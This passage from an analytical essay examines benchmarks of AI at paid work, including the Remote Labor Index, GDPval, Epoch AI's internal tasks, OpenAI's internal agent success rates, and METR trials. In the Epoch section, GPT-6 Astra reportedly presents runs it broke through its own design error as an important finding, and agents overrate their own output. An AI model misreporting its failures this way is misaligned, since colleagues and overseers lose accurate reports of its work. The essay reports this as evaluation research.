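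For software, a lag fits the evidence better. Maintainers seem to have accepted a fairly steady share of passing patches as models improved, and the failures moved from code that did not work to code that was merely untidy. Projects can also write down many of their conventions, and formatting tools can check some of them automatically. Feedback on this sort of work is reasonably quick and clear, but developers had not built it into the tests.

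Standards may also change. METR raises the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less once AI systems do most of the programming, because these systems have memorised more and type faster than people. It thinks this somewhat unlikely, since both become more useful as a project grows. Maintainers might instead become stricter if they have to deal with many more patches.

For research judgment, the evidence does not favour either reading. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in a year is real improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings or say how far a borderline design is from a useful one. This matters because recursive self-improvement would need AI systems to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code for them. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial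 step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

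## Tests built from paid work

Software and AI research make up a small part of paid computer work. Freelancers also edit videos and draw floor plans, and office staff spend much of their time on reports and spreadsheets. Several groups have built tests from this kind of work, in which people judge whether an AI's result is as good as a professional's. In February 2026, the best model on one of these tests matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons, while the best model on another did so on 4% of projects.

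### The Remote Labor Index

The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample consists of the brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished product. After several rounds of checking, the team had 240 projects, including some from other sources. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations that show off their features.

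An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional and must deliver the finished product. Three people then each spend about 11 minutes comparing the agent's work with the professional's. They vote on whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority votes yes.

At launch, the best agent, a commercial product named Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the roughly $144,000 that the whole set had cost, so they were mostly cheap jobs. Across all the agents, judges cited poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

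The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree on about 94% of it, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges handle borderline work, which becomes more common as AI improves, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall. They also audit every AI deliverable that the judges accept. This catches mistaken acceptances but not mistaken rejections, so any remaining error probably makes the acceptance rate slightly too low.

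The projects are not a random sample of remote work either, so an automation rate of 16% doesn't mean that AI can do 16% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, and the agents would probably have struggled with many of those. But they also left out back-end programming, which AI does well, because judges can't inspect it in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and is weighted heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D work.

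That is roughly where the index stood in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, counting only the 218 projects the team had evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. The missing projects hardly matter, because Fable 5's rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

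These models had more time and better tools than the ones tested at launch. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, plus a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Some of the rise probably comes from these changes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the extra time and software and still scored only about 4%, so those alone did not achieve much, but the Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful. Comparing models within the July round avoids most of this problem. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

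The automation rate does not include those costs. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget on every project, each success would have cost almost $950, which is more than the average professional charged. The actual cost was lower, because the team set the budget high enough for most projects to finish within it. But a client would also have to pay somebody to find out which deliverables were good.

AI cannot yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on four earlier models until it accepted about as much of their work as human judges had, which was 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open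 the 3D model in the right program to notice this. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but it would have made progress look far too fast. Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, its acceptance rate rose almost sixfold, while the human judges' rate rose two and a half times.

The index also shows that METR's time horizons do not carry over to all remote work. On RLI projects, a model's success rate does not fall as the human time rises, and if anything it goes up slightly. Current agents fail at transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, even when a professional could do it quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks therefore does not imply that an agent will complete a 29-hour animation or a two-hour transcription.

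### GDPval

The 74% comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these they picked 44 occupations that consist mainly of digital tasks and have the highest total earnings, about $3 trillion a year combined. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The published scores use a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

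Experts in the same occupation then see the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed 71% of the time. That is well below the figure for RLI, but agreement was harder to reach here because the human and AI work was much closer in quality.

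The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's work as better than the human's or just as good. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the AI's favour, parity is slightly above 50%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored above that level, and experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's.

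An expert's preference still doesn't show whether either piece of work was good enough to use, or how much harm the mistakes in the losing 26% would have done. Experts also consider appearance. The model that led at launch was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An employer might reasonably prefer a plainer document with correct numbers.

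Progress on GDPval was also quick before its launch. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by changing its prompt. One change, telling the model to check its documents by looking at them as images, eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

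The main weakness of GDPval is that its task descriptions contain everything the model needs to know, while people at work often have to find out what the client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less of this context. They also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Brand and Burnham noticed a smaller problem, which gets worse with time. About 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

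Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval as a way to predict AI's economic effects, since statistics on adoption and growth lag behind capability. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that GDPval was failing at this, because AI had reached parity with the experts and its economic effects were still muted. That seems premature, since the test was less than half a year old and a leading indicator is supposed to move before what it predicts. The essay is more convincing on why high scores might not carry over to ordinary jobs. Designers want benchmarks they can run automatically, quickly and often, which limits them to clean, closed-ended tasks, while real work is often messy and vague. GDPval is slower to run because people grade it, but its tasks are still clean.

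In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, so a test should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. GDPval's breadth suits a question about office work in general, but someone watching for a discontinuity that begins inside AI research would learn little from a test of price quotes and insurance reports.

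### Why the two scores are so far apart

Differences between the tests, rather than between the models, best explain the gap between 74% and 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 held the top RLI score in February 2026, and a third-party version of GDPval suggested that it would have beaten GPT-5.2 Pro on the original test too.

Length may not explain the low RLI scores, even though RLI projects take about four times as long on average and Brand and Burnham suggested length as one reason. In the July results, longer projects within RLI were no harder for AI than shorter ones. APEX-Agents, a third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, is further evidence against length. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take an expert only about two hours, but the top score at the time was 30%. Its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models and mixed the useful files with irrelevant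 ones.

A difference in context doesn't explain the gap either, because RLI briefs are as complete as GDPval's. The type of output probably explains most of it. GDPval mainly asks for text, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. RLI mostly asks for things that people look at or listen to, and agents that make them must see what is wrong with a rendering and fix it in a graphical program. Current models are much weaker at this. RLI's set-up also makes it harder, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on its Linux machines, so agents have to use less capable substitutes. The agents' few successes on RLI at launch only partly fit this explanation. Some, such as writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts, were closer to GDPval's tasks, but most were creative projects, especially audio and image work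 such as separating vocals from a backing track or designing a logo.

The two tests also use different standards. RLI judges decide whether a client would accept the work, and one serious fault can be enough to reject it. A floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch is useless however good it looks. In GDPval, the AI's document can be flawed and still win if the expert thinks the human's is worse.

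Neither score is the better estimate of AI's general ability to do paid work, and averaging them would be meaningless. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on either test rise, mostly by helping with isolated tasks. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace whole jobs, because people would still have to plan the work, delegate it and check the results.

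### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested AI models more directly, by giving them its own staff's work. In a small first trial in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tested agents on three tasks from his job, and they failed all three. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. For each task, Ho put the chance that AI would be able to do it by the end of the year at 5% or 10%.

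*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports results from a larger version. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt at each task, without help. Graders checked the work against a list of what Epoch would require from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

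Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. The items they met may have been the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, designed a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Although much of the work was sound, a colleague who received that report would have been worse off than with no report.

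A new round followed on November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

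That last fault makes the others harder to fix. A person who makes a cluttered chart can compare it with a good one and try again. When the Center for AI Safety added the critic to RLI, it noticed a similar problem: agents tended to be too optimistic about their own deliverables. An outside critic helps, but the AI judge's failure shows that a second model can miss the same faults as the first.

The one exception to the poor results was a data centre analysis, in which two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor. This level is lower than the one for employees, but companies pay for such work and have staff who correct it. It is also closer to what RLI measures, since freelancers set the standard there. AI could therefore start to replace work that a firm buys from outside well before it could replace any of the firm's employees.

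Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's combined score from many benchmarks, but 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had been three points ahead on the ECI but level on the tasks. Among the leading models, the index has therefore been a poor guide to which would do Epoch's work better. However, the test has only 11 equally weighted tasks, so a 17-point gap is less than two tasks' worth of marks, and luck could account for some of it if each model has only one attempt.

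The result that no model passed any task may understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, models will keep passing few of those that remain, however much work AI takes over. The standard may also be stricter than the one employees face. Epoch's writers get comments from colleagues before they publish, and in METR's study maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Scoring an Epoch employee's first draft would provide a useful comparison.

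### Level and slope

The three tests give very different pictures of what AI can do, but on each of them the top score has risen since the first results:

| Test | First top score | Later top score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Projects done at least as well as the professional's |
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | Comparisons in which the AI wins or ties |
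| Epoch's own tasks | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) | Requirements met, averaged over tasks |

The score levels mostly support the sceptics. When RLI launched, models that did very well on exams and coding tests could complete almost none of its projects, and the best models still fail five out of six. The leading models on the ECI cannot yet do a research group's routine work to that group's standard. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people mistake benchmark progress for progress in applications. GDPval fits it less well, because AI already outperforms experts there, though only once someone has fully specified the task.

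The growth supports people who judge AI by its trends. In October 2025 it was reasonable to describe AI as far from automating freelance projects, but within about eight months the top score was 6.3 times as high. If the growth were steadily exponential, the score would have doubled every three months. The July models are no longer the newest, as Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Carrying this growth forward is another matter. A percentage can't pass 100, and two points are compatible with many curves. Here are three simple ways to continue from 2.5% and 15.8%:

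| What stays the same every eight months | March 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate gains 13.3 points | 29% | 42% |
| The odds of success multiply by 7.3 | 58% | 91% |
| The rate multiplies by 6.3 | 100% | More than 600% |

The last row is impossible by the end of 2027. The other two both fit the known points exactly, but they describe quite different worlds.

The starting point is also very uncertain because it is based on only six successes. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample, the true rate at launch could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and the growth factor anywhere from 2.7 to 15. The changes to the set-up add error that no formula can remove. The best score rose from 2.5% to 4.2% between October and February, and to 15.8% by July. The critic and the larger budgets arrived in the same period, so this apparent acceleration is poor evidence of a faster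 trend in capability.

Growth factors also exaggerate progress when a score starts near zero, just as percentage points hide it near the top. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are a fairer basis for comparing the tests. The top odds on RLI doubled about every 2.8 months, with a plausible range of two to five. On GDPval they doubled about every three months. METR's results imply something similar: if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the success curve has a slope of 0.86, the odds on a software task of fixed length double every 4.2 months. (Epoch's two rounds are too close together for a comparison, and OpenAI's best score did not change between them.)

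These rough figures come from very few data points, but they don't suggest that AI is improving much more slowly at freelance projects than at software. The low score on RLI seems to reflect a late start more than slow progress. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that automation is decades away, although the figures don't show how quickly clients would adopt the agents.

The remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI has already done, and in a different way. The early successes were mostly in work that models can do through text, code, or image and sound generation, while many of the failures Mazeika and colleagues describe came from agents that could not check their own work. If the remaining projects mainly need better vision and use of graphical software, further gains will depend on progress in those skills. Running a launch model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the July set-up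 would show how much of the rise came from the tools, and running Fable 5.2 on it would add a third point to the trend.

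## Success rates on staff tasks inside AI companies

People chose the freelance projects and Epoch's assignments as tests. AI companies also have evidence from the requests their own researchers send to agents every working day. Nobody writes these requests to measure a model, so they include the vague and messy work that benchmarks leave out.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

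| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates have risen quickly but are far below what METR's chart suggests. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the slope of 0.86 used earlier would complete about 91% of tasks in the shorter band and 84% in the longer one.

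### How OpenAI counted successes

An earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), explains the method. OpenAI examined its research staff's sessions with coding agents. The data cover most but not all of this use, and "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would take, which was estimated rather than timed, as with METR's longest tasks.

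OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and the reported rate was 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI also left points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users out of its trend chart. It updated its method for the November figures, so some of these rules may have changed.

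The classifier may also overstate success, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did when it scored newer models far too highly. Outcomes were easier for OpenAI's classifier to judge, because it counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, but that biases the sample back towards checkable work.

The standard is stricter than METR's in one respect, because a task that the agent finishes after a researcher steps in does not count as an unaided success. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Counting assisted successes would have given a success rate more than double the unaided rate for those tasks. An intervention could be a rescue or the answer to a question that a clearer request would have made unnecessary.

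Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Some of the other 75% of these coding requests presumably succeeded with help, so *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in describing them all as failures.

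Agents can be valuable even if their success rate is low. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people on what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, and people who run several agents can discard the failed attempts.

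In its September post, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with agents needing help on most half-day tasks, because everyday requests are often poorly defined and the success rates count only work done without help.

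### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the new data to criticize forecasts based on time horizons. Naam agrees with the common complaint that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

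Each ratio divides one estimate by another. The larger is the 80% horizon that METR would be expected to find for a model, which Naam calculates from the model's score on Epoch's index, the ECI. The smaller is the 80% horizon on the company's own tasks, which Naam also calls a central estimate. None of OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two hours or more is close to 80%, so this horizon depends on much shorter tasks and on the curve that joins the points.

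Naam also converts the ECI score of the best model available on September 1, whichever company made it. The result is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the internal horizons in minutes, and if Naam used the same ones throughout, the remaining figures follow:

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own tasks | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
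| Inferred from its own model's ECI score | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Inferred for the best model on September 1 | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

Google's internal figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to October 13. Consistent with that figure, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The two companies' horizons are similar, which mildly supports both, although their staff may give agents quite different work.

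A rough calculation suggests that 12 minutes is about right for OpenAI. The calculation uses the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Drawing METR's curve through the two October rates at those lengths gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the rates. If the rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

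A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that factor stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given horizon on OpenAI's staff tasks about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmarks. That delay is substantial but short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take.

### Whether the index conversion misleads

In an addendum, Naam discusses the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure to start from. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon, so an error of five points would double or halve Naam's ratio. That correspondence is also based on models with shorter horizons than the newest ones.

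METR's November result provides a check that doesn't rely on the index. A 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 0.86 gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours, somewhat longer than the 6.6 hours Naam appears to use for OpenAI. However, some models have a flatter curve. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, and the same proportion here would give between three and four hours. If OpenAI's staff were mainly using a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the ratio would therefore be between 15 and 40. The conversion may have exaggerated the gap by a factor of two, but there is a gap even without it.

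The larger ratios, 133 and 177, are much less reliable. With the usual slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 134 hours, or more than three working weeks, but METR estimated about one week for recent models in an update more than two months later. These ratios also compare one company's staff tasks with what may be another company's model, so part of the gap could come from the best model being ahead of OpenAI's and Google's.

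Naam also considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead and that results on its own staff tasks would look different. Anthropic's published measure does not settle this, because it covers how much of the company's work Claude leads, whereas OpenAI's figures cover how often an agent succeeds at a task it is given. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

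### What staff choose to delegate

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but researchers change what they ask for as agents improve. OpenAI said in its September post that staff were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and cautioned in its November post that the rise in success rates might partly reflect changes in what staff chose to delegate.

Grouping tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that, among tasks of similar length, agents succeed on 60% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones. If the harder ones grow from a quarter of the requests to three quarters, the success rate falls from 50% to 30% even though the agents haven't changed. In that case, OpenAI's figures would understate progress, and the growing gap Naam describes could come from researchers giving agents harder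 tasks.

The bias could equally run the other way, because researchers learn what agents are good at and may stop giving them tasks they have little chance of completing. OpenAI's breakdown of agents' output shows a notable increase in monitoring runs between January and August, and agents later succeeded at monitoring 79% of the time. At the August-to-October rates, inference and serving code alone would produce an average success rate of 25%, while a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% inference and serving code would produce 46%. A change that extreme could therefore account for nearly all of the rise since March. Nothing suggests the mix changed that much, but the published totals cannot rule out a smaller change.

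Leaving the mix aside, OpenAI's rates do not show slower progress than METR's. The odds of unaided success doubled every 4.6 months on the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months on the longer ones, close to the 4.2 months that METR's latest trend implies. This is hard to square with Naam's finding that real-world progress is far behind the forecasts, until one draws the curve through the March rates as well:

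| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so it reaches 80% only at very short lengths. These are crude estimates from four numbers and cover a longer period than Naam's, but they suggest that the slow growth Naam found may be specific to high success rates. That slow growth matters to employers who need reliable agents, but it is weak evidence that agents' abilities have stopped keeping up with the benchmarks.

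### Impossible and badly specified tasks

METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken or confusing, but nobody screens the requests that a company's researchers give to agents. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result from data that a colleague has deleted, or to make an evaluation faster without saying how much accuracy they are willing to lose. No agent, however capable, can reliably complete such requests without help, even when the task is short.

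A simple way to represent this is to multiply METR's curve by a ceiling *c*, the share of tasks that a perfect agent could complete without help:

P(t) = c / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The horizon for a success rate *p* is then

t(p) = h × (c/p − 1)^(1/b)

and it exists only if *p* is below *c*. Take the earlier example, with *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 0.86, and assume that 15% of tasks are impossible or too badly specified, so that *c* is 0.85. For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the horizon drops from 3.2 hours to about 40 minutes. For the 50% horizon, the term falls only from 1 to 0.7, and the horizon drops from 16 hours to 10.6. Other ceilings give these results:

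| Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 0.95 | 14.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 0.90 | 12.3 hours | 86 minutes |
| 0.85 | 10.6 hours | 38 minutes |
| 0.82 | 9.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.80 | 8.8 hours | None |

The 80% horizon is so sensitive to bad requests because an agent has to succeed on nearly every possible task to reach it. If bad requests cap overall success at 85%, the agent needs a 94% success rate on the sound tasks to reach 80% overall, and it manages that only on short ones. A modest share of bad requests can therefore make an agent look far less capable at 80% than it does on a benchmark that excludes them. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for judging whether an employer can rely on an agent, but poor for judging whether benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do.

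With a ceiling of 0.82, the example has an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, almost the same as OpenAI's. Bad requests alone can't explain OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks, though they might explain its 80% horizon. With a 16-hour horizon and a ceiling of 0.85, an agent should complete 69% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 60% of four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35%. Without a ceiling, the predictions would be 82% and 71%, so the ceiling accounts for only about a third of the gap between those predictions and OpenAI's results.

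To close the rest of the gap, the ceiling would have to be about 0.5, meaning roughly half of what OpenAI's researchers ask for would be impossible to do without help. That share seems too high for the work as a whole, and it can't apply to monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time. Bad requests might be much more common in some kinds of work than in others, but no published figure shows this.

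A constant ceiling doesn't explain slow growth either, because it shortens every model's 80% horizon by the same factor and so leaves the doubling time unchanged. A falling ceiling could explain it. If researchers became more ambitious and the share of sound requests fell from 88% to 85%, the 80% horizon in the example would drop from 66 minutes to 38, offsetting almost three months of growth at METR's pace. Such a small drop in the share of sound requests would be very hard to notice.

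### Whose hours

The two sets of figures may also measure task length differently. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to the code take, and on issues from METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take "a human", without specifying how well that person knows the company's code. If the estimates assume an OpenAI researcher who already knows it, a three-hour task on OpenAI's scale could be 15 to 54 hours on METR's.

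Suppose the difference is tenfold. A 40-hour horizon on METR's scale is then a four-hour horizon in staff time. Adding the ceiling of 0.85 brings the predictions close to what OpenAI found:

| Assumptions | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour horizon | 91% | 84% |
| 40-hour horizon, ceiling of 0.85 | 77% | 72% |
| 4-hour horizon, ceiling of 0.85 | 49% | 36% |
| OpenAI's result for October | 46% | 35% |

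The third set of assumptions also gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. This match proves little, because two adjustable numbers can usually fit two results, and the factor of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of issues at one organisation. But neither assumption is far-fetched, and together they would explain nearly all of the gap even if METR's measurements are correct. Messier work and stricter standards probably explain some of it too. If so, the difference in hours would be smaller than tenfold.

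Naam would still be right about how people use the chart. On these assumptions, a model that can do a clean task that would take a newcomer a week can do about half a day of an experienced employee's work, and only if the request is sound and a 50% chance of success is acceptable. A forecast that treats METR's hours as staff hours would therefore give too early a date for when agents can replace staff. The error would be fairly constant, about a year if the factor is ten and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

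A general difference in hours cannot explain why the rates for monitoring and serving code still differ by a factor of three, because both come from the same company over the same 11 weeks. The difference might be due to the length of the tasks, or to how easily an agent can tell that it has made a mistake. OpenAI could investigate this by giving newly hired contractors a sample of its requests, sorted by type, and timing them. The share of requests that the contractors could not finish without asking for help would also provide the first real estimate of the ceiling.

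## From finished tasks to finished output

OpenAI's success rates are for agents working alone, but most people who use AI at work supervise it, correct it and combine its output with their own. For them the relevant measure is uplift, the change in speed or output from having access to AI. Even an agent that usually succeeds can slow people down if they have to check everything it does.

### Trials with experienced developers

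In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of AI tools from that spring. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each on large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The 19% slowdown contradicted predictions made before the trial, which ranged from a 24% to a 40% speed-up, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Fortune reports that two of the researchers, Nate Rush and Joel Becker, avoided sweeping conclusions because the sample was small and specialised, and did not rule out that later tools would help. The slowdown figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement still matters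 because many later claims about productivity rely on self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, gave the results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
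| 10 of the originals, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that takes 18% less time is done 1.22 times as fast. Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not show that AI helped. But METR thinks they understate the speed-up, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

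A few missing tasks like that can make a large difference to the measured saving. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial records a saving of 4%. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. In its progress report, METR concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. The change of direction since early 2025 is therefore believable, but its size is unknown.

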